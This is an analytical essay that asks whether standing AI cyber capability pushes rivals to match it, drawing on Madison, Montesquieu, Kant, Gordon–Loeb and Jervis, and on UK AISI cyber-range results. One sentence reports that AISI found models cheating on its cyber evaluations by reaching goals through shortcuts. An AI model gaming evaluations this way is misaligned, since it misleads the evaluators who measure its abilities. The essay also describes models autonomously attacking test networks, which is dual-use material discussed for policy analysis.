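# Does standing AI capability in peacetime lead rivals to match it?

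## The claim that readiness in peacetime spreads, and what it means for AI

A standing capability is one that its holder keeps ready for use at all times, rather than building or raising it when danger appears. The classic case is the standing army, whose soldiers draw pay and train while their country is at peace. Eighteenth-century political writers observed that such readiness tends to spread. Once one state kept an army in peacetime, its neighbours did too, even those that had no quarrel with anyone. The question now is whether readiness in artificial intelligence (AI) spreads in the same way. Some developers have trained models that they say can find and exploit software flaws as well as skilled human specialists, and they keep those models ready whether or not an attack is under way. If one company or state holds such a model, its rivals have to decide whether they need one too.

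### Madison's argument

James Madison made the argument in *The Federalist 41*, published in the New York *Independent Journal* on 19 January 1788 as part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. The Constitution gave the federal government an indefinite power to raise troops and maintain them in peace as well as in war. Many Americans distrusted peacetime armies, which a government can use against its own citizens, and critics wanted the Constitution to restrict such armies.

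Madison argued that because a constitution binds only the country that adopts it, a rule against readiness disarms only that country. Such a rule might be prudent if the constitution could also hold back every other nation. He wrote that how much defence a country needs depends on "the means and the danger of attack", meaning what an attacker is able to do, how likely an attack is, and how much it would harm the victim. He also expected that a government that feared for its country's survival would break the ban. He thought this worse than having no ban, because each breach would serve as a precedent for further breaches with less excuse.

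The next claim matters most for AI. A nation that constantly maintains a disciplined army, "ready for the service of ambition or revenge", obliges even the most peaceful nations within its reach "to take corresponding precautions".

Madison's main example was France, where Charles VII introduced peacetime military establishments in the fifteenth century. All Europe, Madison wrote, has "followed, or been forced into the example". He argued that if the other nations had not followed, a single monarch would long since have ruled all of Europe, and that the same might still happen if every nation except France disbanded its peacetime forces in 1788. He cited Rome as a case in which nobody kept up, since its veteran legions were more than a match for the untrained courage of everyone else. His account of Charles gives little more than a sequence of events, so it is unclear whether the other rulers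 copied him or had reasons of their own.

Madison did not distinguish between two mechanisms that could fill a continent with armies. Rulers may foresee the danger from a neighbour's army and raise their own. Or rulers who fail to do so may lose their countries, until only armed states remain. Foresight can work within months, but elimination requires wars (or, among companies, bankruptcies) and usually takes much longer. Looking for Madison's effect in AI over a single year therefore means looking for foresight.

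He was also writing as an advocate, and he overstated one of his claims. He wrote that the means and danger of attack will always determine a country's defences, and that nothing else will. Yet two paragraphs later he praised Britain, whose rulers, he said, had never managed, "by real or artificial dangers, to cheat the public" into a large peacetime army. Rulers who invent dangers want an army for some other reason. Peacetime forces can therefore grow without a threat, and a neighbour's army can be a pretext. A company or ministry that points to a rival while asking for money may also be using it as a pretext.

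### Who escapes, and what Madison proposed

Only nations within reach of a standing army have to respond to it. Britain's island position and strong fleet protected it from its neighbours' armies, and Madison credited this with saving British liberty. Distance gave the United States the same security, as long as the states stayed united. Madison argued that a united America with few or no troops would deter foreign powers more than a divided America with a hundred thousand veterans. If the union broke up, the states would become dangerous neighbours to one another. One would raise a peacetime army, as Charles VII had in France, and the rest would copy it for the same reasons Europe's nations had. Madison expected the result to be worse than in Europe, because outside powers would also stir up rivalries among the American states.

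Madison therefore saw union as the main remedy. The next best was the Constitution's limit on army funding, which Congress can appropriate for at most two years at a time. Critics compared this unfavourably with Britain, where Parliament voted the funds every year. Madison replied that the British constitution set no limit and that the yearly vote was only Parliament's habit, while Congress could not exceed two years. Alexander Hamilton had defended the same clause in *Federalist No. 24*. He pointed out that the draft gave the elected legislature, not the executive, the power to raise armies, and he considered the two-year term a real security against keeping troops "without evident necessity".

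The last remedy was a navy, which protects the coast. Madison observed that a treacherous government can never turn ships against its own people's liberties.

None of these safeguards stops a foreign power from arming. Union and distance put a country out of reach, a funding limit makes the government show repeatedly that the danger persists, and a navy defends against the danger and is hard to misuse at home. In the case of AI, distance gives little protection, because an attacker working through a network can reach a computer on another continent about as easily as one in the next street. Disconnecting a system from the internet is the closest equivalent to putting it on an island, but most useful systems need the connection.

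### Montesquieu and Kant on the same pattern

Forty years before Madison, Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of Laws* (Book XIII, on taxation, chapter 17) that a "new distemper" had infected Europe's princes. As soon as one added troops, the rest did the same, "so that nothing is gained thereby but the public ruin". Each monarch kept as many armies on foot as if his people were in danger of extermination. Governments mortgaged their revenues in peacetime to pay for this, and the great princes also paid subsidies for alliances, which Montesquieu thought was generally a waste of money. In a footnote, however, he granted that this military effort was the main support of the European balance, because it checked the great powers. The buildup therefore did gain something, since it kept any one power from getting far enough ahead to rule the others, the same benefit Madison claimed for it.

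The German philosopher Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), making the gradual abolition of standing armies his third preliminary condition for a lasting peace. He argued that such armies menace other states by always appearing ready for war, which leads those states to compete in numbers of armed men, without limit. Peace eventually costs more than a short war would, and a state may attack to be rid of the burden. Kant exempted the periodic, voluntary exercises of citizens who train to protect themselves and their country. He extended the argument to hoarded treasure, which he said other states regard as a threat of war and which would force them to strike early if they could find out how large it was. He also let governments delay abolishing their armies, provided that they kept the aim in view.

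All three writers held that readiness spreads, but they disagreed about the result. For Madison it was continued independence, for Montesquieu it was ruin (with his afterthought about the balance), and for Kant it was eventually war. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were observing the same continent in the same century, Madison had read Montesquieu, and none of them compared the number of states that followed suit with the number that didn't.

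### Six premises

Madison's sentence packs several claims together, and the case of AI may satisfy some of them and fail others. Written out, the argument needs six premises:

1. A rival holds a standing capability.
2. Others are within its reach.
3. They cannot be sure of the rival's intentions.
4. The means and the danger of attack determine how much defence they need.
5. The best defence is the same kind of capability.
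6. They are able to build it.

If all six hold, prudent rivals will match in kind, meaning they will acquire the same sort of capability rather than harden, buy access, ally or negotiate.

Madison wrote explicitly about readiness, reach, and the means and danger of attack. Uncertainty over intentions is a fair paraphrase of him, since an army ready to serve ambition or revenge may one day do so, whatever its current ruler wants. But he never said that the best answer to an army is another army. He called for "corresponding precautions", and a precaution can be large enough to meet a danger without resembling it. In his favourite examples, Britain relied on the sea and a fleet to protect it from the armies of the continent, and he wanted America to rely on a union and a navy. Montesquieu described princes who bought allies as well as troops, and Kant described citizens who drilled at intervals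 and then went home.

The essay's remark about Rome supports its unstated premise. If trained regulars beat untrained men nearly every time, then a country whose neighbor across an open border has a standing army needs one too. This may well be right about land warfare before 1788, but it needs separate evidence for every other technology. In computer security, a bank that fears an attacker with a powerful model has alternatives to training its own. It can repair its software faster, disconnect its oldest machines, or pay to use another company's model.

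Madison also assumed, without stating it, that rivals are able to build an army, and this premise fails in a different way. A small duchy that needs an army but cannot pay for one has to ally, submit or disappear. A duchy protected by high mountains also has no army, but it is safe without one. An observer sees no second army in either case. Likewise, when a state does not train a frontier model, an observer has to find out whether it saw no need or lacked the means.

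Without the premise that rivals respond in kind, the argument shows only that threatened parties will take some precaution. Hardly anyone would deny this about AI. The dispute is over the stronger conclusion that they will respond by building the same capability.

### Models, flaws and restricted release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and computer code, and a single model can draft a contract, write a program or search a program for mistakes. Some mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider make software do what its owner never intended, such as hand over data or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability. Once the software's maker knows about a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, which is corrected code that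 protects only those computers whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about.

A cyber-capable model is one that can find and exploit software flaws at least as well as skilled human specialists. Finding flaws is useful both to attackers, who want to exploit them before they are patched, and to defenders, who want to patch them first.

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The company gave it to the participants in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, rather than to the public.

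Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, which is known as a restricted release, and said it did so because of the danger of attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company was most worried by the model's ability, in internal tests, to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into complete attacks. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog at the time, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to let its customers use models of that class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Willison found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, though the description of the danger came from the company selling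 the model.

### What counts as a standing AI capability

An army is ready when its soldiers, weapons and officers are already in place. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable computers and gives it a task. So a standing AI capability consists of a trained model together with the computers, staff and permission needed to put it to a given use at once.

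A finished model that its developer withholds from the public still counts as standing capability, because the developer can use it immediately. Such models are not rare. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, the models behind the best-known AI products each spend months inside the company before release, and OpenAI was then holding back for months a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Developers often use such models internally. Google's engineers, for example, had a coding assistant that the company did not offer outside. It is less clear whether Anthropic's Glasswing partners had standing capability, because they could use Mythos Preview at once, but only for as long as Anthropic kept their access open.

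Madison's argument is also harder to apply to withheld models because they are easier to hide than a large army. Neighbouring countries could see the army they were responding to. Rivals won't respond to a withheld model they don't know about, and if they only suspect that one exists, they may respond based on a guess.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A group that downloads them has a standing capability, at that model's level, only if it also has the computers and people to run the model. The developer cannot take the weights back, so the group's access is more secure than a Glasswing partner's, though the model may be much weaker.

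Idle computing capacity fails the test for the opposite reason, because the machines exist but the model does not. It resembles Kant's treasure, which is not an army but can be turned into one. Kant argued that other states would treat the treasure as a threat anyway, and a hall full of unused AI chips could easily alarm a rival even though it isn't a standing capability. If the owner does have a trained model, spare machines determine how many copies can work at once, so their number matters roughly as the number of regiments did to a king.

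A staffed cyber command, a military organisation that attacks and defends computer networks, is the closest modern counterpart to Madison's disciplined army. Its staff are paid, practised and under orders. It is a standing capability, but it becomes a standing AI capability only when its staff have a model they can use. A model is not enough by itself, because somebody has to choose the targets, know something about them and have the authority to act.

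The hardest case is a laboratory that has no such model but could train one within months. By the definition, it has no standing capability, because it would have to build the model when danger appeared. How much this matters depends largely on how much warning it gets. If the danger takes a year to develop, a laboratory that needs four months to train a model is nearly as well placed as one that already has it. If a rival can attack on the day it finishes training, the laboratory would have no model of its own for the next four months, and a standing capability would prevent that gap. A country in 1788 with no standing army, but with many farmers who owned muskets, was in much the same position.

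### Where a model differs from an army

The comparison with armies breaks down in three places, and each of them affects the premises.

Software is easy to copy, so whoever obtains a model's weights and has the computers to run it gains the capability without repeating the training. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier training run at close to a billion dollars in 2025, on hardware that American export controls aim to keep from adversaries, and concluded that a foreign state could find it far more attractive to steal a finished model than to build one. A rival that can't build such a model might therefore still match the capability in kind, by stealing the model from its first holder. France did not face this risk with its army, because a regiment can't be copied.

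The commentary's evidence for the danger of theft is weaker than its conclusion. It cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who in July 2025 accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the American developer xAI. Neither incident involved the theft of a finished frontier model's weights. Google's description of its own security may be more telling. It described its Gemini 2.5 model as being in line with the second of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has set out for AI developers. The fifth and highest level is for protection against the world's most elite attackers.

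*A model becomes outdated within months.* Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, restricting access to organisations such as the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said it was more capable than all its earlier releases. Fable 5 came with safeguards that prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it, while organisations that already had Mythos Preview received a separate successor, Claude Mythos 5.

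An advantage that expires this fast weakens the case for matching it, since a rival who waits may face a different danger by the time it has built anything. A holder who wants to stay ready also has to keep training new models, as if a king had to raise his army again every year. Madison's two-year limit on funds would be a weak check here, because at anything like this pace a legislature would approve money for one model and return to the subject several models later.

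*The same model earns money in peacetime.* Soldiers without a war cost money and bring in none. Montesquieu thought this expense ended in public ruin, and Kant thought it led states to start wars to escape it. A frontier model, by contrast, is a product. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it called the model's strength in security a direct result of its wider ability to understand and modify complex software. As long as customers pay for that wider ability, the cost of readiness is a far smaller burden for a developer than it was for a king.

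Commercial demand also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A prince who raised an army after Charles VII had to consider his nobles and subjects as well as the French, but he had no commercial motive. A company that trains a cyber-capable model after Anthropic may only have wanted to sell a better coding assistant, and might have trained the same model on the same date if Mythos Preview had never existed. Such parallel development, in which rivals build similar things for their own reasons, is easy to mistake for imitation, in which one acquires a capability because a rival has it. Most of Madison's evidence in the case of Charles VII was the order of events, which cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires evidence that the others changed course when they learned of the rival's capability, such as by raising a budget, bringing forward a release or dropping a plan.

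## How much defence the means and danger of attack call for

According to the fourth of the six premises, the means and danger of attack determine how much defence a threatened party needs. Madison offered this both as advice to governments and as a prediction that defences would "in fact be ever determined by these rules, and by no others". The advice can be right even if the prediction is wrong, because governments may arm for bad reasons.

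Madison gave grounds to doubt the prediction. If the American union broke up, he expected "the fears of the weaker or the ambition of the stronger" states to bring in peacetime armies. A strong state that arms out of ambition is not following his rule, so the rule covers at most those who respond to another's capability. These are the parties that matter here, since the question is whether rivals match a capability, not why its first holder built it.

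### A strong friend and a weak enemy

Countries and organisations need little defence against anyone who lacks either the means or the desire to attack them. France has the means to defeat Belgium, but Belgium does not keep an army large enough to stop a French invasion because it sees almost no danger of one. A criminal gang may be eager to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom, but if it does not know how, the hospital has little to fear from it for now.

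A weak enemy usually needed years to recruit and train an army, and its neighbours could watch it do so. A gang that gets hold of a cyber-capable model could become dangerous within days, without any change in its aims.

A friend's model can also create danger. A bank may trust Anthropic completely and still worry about Mythos Preview, because a thief could copy the weights, or another developer could reach the same level and publish its model. The bank cannot identify the attackers it is preparing for, so it has to base its defences largely on what the best models can do, whereas a king who knew his neighbours could give more weight to what they wanted.

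### The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They multiplied the chance t that somebody attacks by the loss λ from a successful attack to get L, which is close to what Madison meant by danger. If the chance of an attack is one in ten and a breach would cost $100 million, L is $10 million. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The means of attack affect v, since a more capable attacker succeeds more often against the same defences.

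A firm that spends nothing extra should expect to lose vL. If it spends an amount z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb examined two forms that this function might take. The simpler one is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α measures how much protection each unit of spending buys, and β, which is at least 1, also makes spending more productive as it rises. With β = 1, the first 1/α dollars cut the chance of a breach in half. Halving it again takes twice as much money.

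The firm gains [v − S(z, v)]L from the lower risk and pays z for it. It should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. With β = 1, it reaches that point when vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1, so the best spending is

z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the firm should spend nothing.

The table applies this formula to an imaginary firm with v = 0.5, meaning an attack succeeds half the time unless the firm spends more.

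| Danger (L) | Protection per dollar (α) | Best spending | Chance an attack succeeds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.00001 | $607,000 | 7% |
| $20 million | 0.00001 | $900,000 | 5% |
| $10 million | 0.000001 | $1.24 million | 22% |
| $10 million | 0.0000002 | nothing | 50% |

Doubling the danger raises the best level of defence spending by only 48%, because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. This is consistent with Madison's advice, since more danger still calls for more defence, though not proportionally more.

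Changing α weakens the rule more. If each dollar buys a tenth as much protection while the danger stays at $10 million, the firm should spend about twice as much, yet it would still be three times as likely to suffer a breach when attacked. As α falls further, the best level of spending peaks at $1.25 million, a quarter of the $5 million the firm would expect to lose without extra defence, and then drops. Once each dollar buys a fiftieth of the original protection, the firm should spend nothing on extra defence. A stronger attacker can therefore lead a sensible defender to spend more or to stop spending, depending on how much protection its money still buys.

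α depends on both the attacker and the defender. Someone defending Madison could reply that α is already part of the means of attack, and this is partly right, since a better attacker makes every dollar of defence less effective. But a bank with modern software and a hospital with twenty-year-old machines can face the same attacker and the same danger, and get very different protection for the same money. AI tools that find flaws may also raise α by making repairs cheaper, though whether they help attackers more is a separate question.

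Madison came close to this point in his passage on the navy. New York had an extensive coast, an important island district, and a river navigable for more than fifty leagues. He wrote that if the exposed states had to fortify themselves with only their own resources, the cost would almost consume what they were protecting. He meant this as an argument for union, but it also implies that the cost of defence matters.

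Gordon and Loeb's other function describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. With α = 0.00001 and a potential loss L of $400,000, extra spending pays only if the vulnerability v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. The information is already safe enough below that range, and protecting it costs more than it saves above that range. For example, if too many people know that a firm wants to sell a division, the plan will probably leak whatever the firm does.

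The formula also applies to a strong friend and a weak enemy. It multiplies means by danger, so a change in one matters most when the other is already high. Suppose a breach would cost $100 million and α is 0.00001. A friend whose attack would succeed nine times in ten, but who has only a one-in-2,000 chance of attacking, calls for no extra spending. Neither does an enemy who is 90% likely to attack but succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If that enemy then acquires a model that lets it succeed half the time, the best level of spending rises from nothing to about $2 million, even though the enemy is no more hostile than before.

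This doesn't mean that the money should go on a rival model. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can spend in small steps, and they noted that a large enough fixed cost makes any investment uneconomic. Training a frontier model has a fixed cost of close to a billion dollars. Under all their assumptions, the best amount to spend is less than the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. (For their two functions it never exceeds 37% of that loss, though later work constructed others that justify spending half.) A bank that expects attacks to cost it $50 million over a model's useful life can justify faster repairs or a subscription to somebody else's model as protection, but not a billion-dollar model of its own. Only a developer that expects to sell its model, or a state that fears far larger losses, could find it worth training one to match a rival's.

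For states, the formula is a rough guide at best. Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed a firm that cares only about its average loss, whereas a government would pay more than that average to avoid a small chance of ruin. A state that finds its own defence too expensive is unlikely to accept an even chance of conquest, and will probably look for an ally. The formula also treats the chance of attack as fixed, so it ignores deterrence and attackers who pick the weakest target. In models where the attacker reacts to the defence, the best level of spending is generally substantially higher. Gordon and Loeb also considered only a single period, so nobody in their model gains by moving first. These omissions are serious because speed and deterrence are two of the main reasons for a state to hold a standing capability.

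### How military budgets respond to danger

Military budgets offer one way to check Madison's prediction about what governments do. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (2012), Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's chance of becoming involved in a fatal military dispute with another state by combining estimates for pairs of countries. They then tested how well this probability explained military spending, alongside arms races, the defence budgets of friendly countries, actual fighting, civil war, democracy and the size of the economy.

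Nordhaus and his co-authors wanted to know whether governments spend more on defence when conflict is merely likely, so they estimated the risk of conflict in advance. Simply comparing wars with budgets would exaggerate the effect of foresight, because fighting raises a country's spending whether or not it saw the war coming.

They found that a rise of one percentage point in the probability of a fatal dispute led to a 3% increase in military spending. On this estimate, a country whose risk rose from 2% to 7% would spend about 15% more, other things being equal. This is good evidence that danger affects defence spending before any fighting starts, and it comes from far more cases than Madison had. Other things may affect spending too, and we can't tell from budget totals whether a threatened country bought the same weapons as its rival, built fortifications or paid its soldiers more.

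Other research on motives also conflicts with Madison's "by no others". *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a study of five great powers, considered ambition, fear and legitimacy as reasons for states to raise military spending. Only fear fits his rule. The study's cases include France coping with Germany and Germany making two failed bids to dominate Europe, which suggests that a country that follows the rule can have a neighbour that doesn't. Political institutions also seem to matter. During the long nineteenth century, democracies adjusted their military investment to foreign threats more closely than autocracies did, perhaps because autocrats also wanted armies for other purposes.

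### Measuring the means of cyber attack

Madison could measure the means of attack by counting regiments, and the closest equivalent for AI is a test of how well a model can attack a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built several such networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

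AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of its cyber ranges, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The target was easy because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell from this test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems.

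That failure did not last long. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A developer can therefore increase the means of attack without announcing a new model, which makes it harder for rivals to know what they are responding to.

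AISI also tracks how fast these abilities grow. It gives models shorter security tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

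The growth rate also depends on how much computing a tester allows. AISI's original estimates limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper and raised the estimate for the best models from tasks of roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A defender who relies on the estimates made with the lower limit may underestimate an attacker willing to pay for more computing.

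These figures are imprecise. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the best models solve nearly all of them, so the test can barely distinguish between those models. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may get credit for skills it hasn't shown. The computing limit lowers the estimates and cheating may raise them, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

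The latest result came from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

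The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra may refer to its fastest run.) Computing costs this low would deter few attackers who had the model.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still called the results a conservative estimate of what the models can do, because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve performance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, found a similar jump on different tests, with GPT-6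 Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34.

### From means to danger

Few people can use a model that its developer keeps to itself, so the danger also depends on how quickly weaker parties catch up. In July 2026, AISI reported that open models, whose developers publish the weights, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that these figures did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

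The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It was still far behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average against their 28.5, and it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in a separate test. A weak enemy could thus obtain some of the means of attack within months, but not yet the reliability of the best models.

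All these tests measure the means of attack. They help to estimate Gordon and Loeb's v, but not t or λ, because they don't measure how many people want to attack a given hospital or what a breach there would cost. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless treated Zero Energy as a reason for everyone to reconsider their risk. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, was more careful about the test itself. He said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

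Another measure of attackers' means is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, because this is how long owners have to install the patch. A firm that installs patches once a week is safe if attackers need a month to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, but it can be exposed for six days if they need only one. Haigh advised organisations to identify and fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", which makes sense only if the NCSC expects some attackers to move about that fast. Faster exploitation raises v for every firm that keeps to its old schedule, and the direct remedy is to patch faster.

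He also recommended disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, retiring old machines that nobody can patch, and preparing to recover from a breach. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The agency was responding to a large increase in the means of attack, and it advised ordinary organisations to harden their systems rather than acquire similar means of attack.

### Worst cases, inflated threats and habit

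One objection to Madison's rule is that planners assume the worst. They prepare for what a rival could do, regardless of how likely it is, so they consider only the means of attack and not the danger. This can be reasonable if a rival's intentions can change faster than a defence can grow. In the Gordon–Loeb model, exaggerating the danger also raises spending less than proportionately. The firm that should spend $607,000 when it faces a one-in-ten chance of an attack and a $100 million loss will spend about $2.1 million if it treats the attack as certain. A tenfold exaggeration of the danger therefore raises its spending about three and a half times. Governments also don't seem to ignore likelihood altogether, since Nordhaus and his co-authors found that budgets vary with the probability of conflict.

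Inflated threats are harder to deal with, because the people who describe a danger often profit from it. Anthropic sells the model whose risks it announced, security companies sell protection, and an agency that warns of attacks may hope for a larger budget. Madison recognised the problem when he wrote of "artificial dangers". Independent tests, such as AISI's, help with part of it. AISI does not sell models, it publishes long lists of caveats, and its results can cast doubt on a developer's claims, as when GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt. But the tests measure only the means of attack. The likelihood and cost of an attack remain matters of judgement, which leaves plenty of room for exaggeration. A buyer should give more weight to a claim about what a model did in a test than to one about how many attackers are coming.

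Budgets also follow habit. A ministry usually starts from last year's figure and adjusts it, whatever has happened abroad. For armies this mostly delayed the response, because a neighbour's forces also grew slowly, and a budget that lagged by a year or two could still follow the danger. The delay matters much more if the means of attack grow at the pace AISI measured. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a defender who plans for last year's attackers will face ones who can handle tasks about six times as long. Since habit tends to keep old plans in place, an organisation that rewrites its plans within weeks of a rival's announcement is probably reacting to something.

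## Whether AI favours attack or defence, and whether rivals can tell the two apart

A rival's cyber-capable model is less alarming if such models help defenders more than attackers, or if outsiders can see that the rival uses its model only for defence. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) treated these as the two main variables that determine how far one state's arms threaten another. He wanted to know when peaceful states can escape the security dilemma, in which what one side does to be safer makes another side less safe.

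### Jervis's four situations

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort on each side. Jervis divided it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, it can answer a build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with one that is smaller still, and the competition dies down. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

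Distinguishability is whether an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. Jervis expected that where this is possible, peaceful states would recognise one another and could ban weapons useful for attack. They would also get a warning, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before it can use them. A state that can count on this warning has less need for a large standing capability in peacetime.

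The two variables produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors. Arms races are likely, and crises tempt both sides to strike first. | Arms still worry the neighbours, but peaceful states can respond slowly and with smaller forces. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone and get warning of aggression, but an attack may still succeed. | Peaceful states have little to fear, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. |

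Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right, because fortifications make attack difficult but the armies that support them can also advance. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left. Its leaders armed and mobilised in the belief that attack had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns soon showed that they were wrong. Jervis argued that if they had understood their own weapons, Europe would have been at the bottom right, the safest situation. States act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly mistaken even about weapons they have owned for years.

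### One model for both jobs

Cyber-capable models belong in the top row of the table because attackers and defenders use them in the same way, to search for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attack, shifting the balance between them unpredictably.

AI was used for both defence and attack in the spring of 2026. While Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using an AI model to find a zero-day, build an exploit and use it, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password.

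It is much harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. A simple calculation shows that the answer can change as models improve.

### A thousand unknown flaws

Suppose that a set of widely used programs contains 1,000 flaws that nobody has found. Attackers find a share *a* of them. Defenders, searching independently, find and patch a share *d*. Attackers then hold 1,000·*a* flaws, and the chance that defenders have missed any one of these is 1 − *d*. The number that stay open to attack is therefore

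1,000 · a · (1 − d)

| Attackers find (a) | Defenders find and patch (d) | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 810 |

When both sides are equally able, the danger rises until each finds half of the flaws, and then it falls. If both start by finding 10%, defenders are less safe than they were at the start until both reach 90%. At 99%, only about ten flaws stay open.

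Unequal ability matters far more. Defenders with the better model are left with 10 open flaws, while defenders shut out of it are left with 810. This is a strong argument for having access to a model as good as a rival's, but the formula doesn't include a defender's own ability to attack. A bank that raises *d* from 10% to 90% with a rented model is as safe as one that does so with a model it trained, as long as nobody cuts off its access.

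Open flaws also can't be counted as breaches. An attacker may need only one flaw or may have to combine several, so a defender with ten flaws left may still be unsafe, and having 810 left will not lead to 810 attacks.

### How the balance changes with scale

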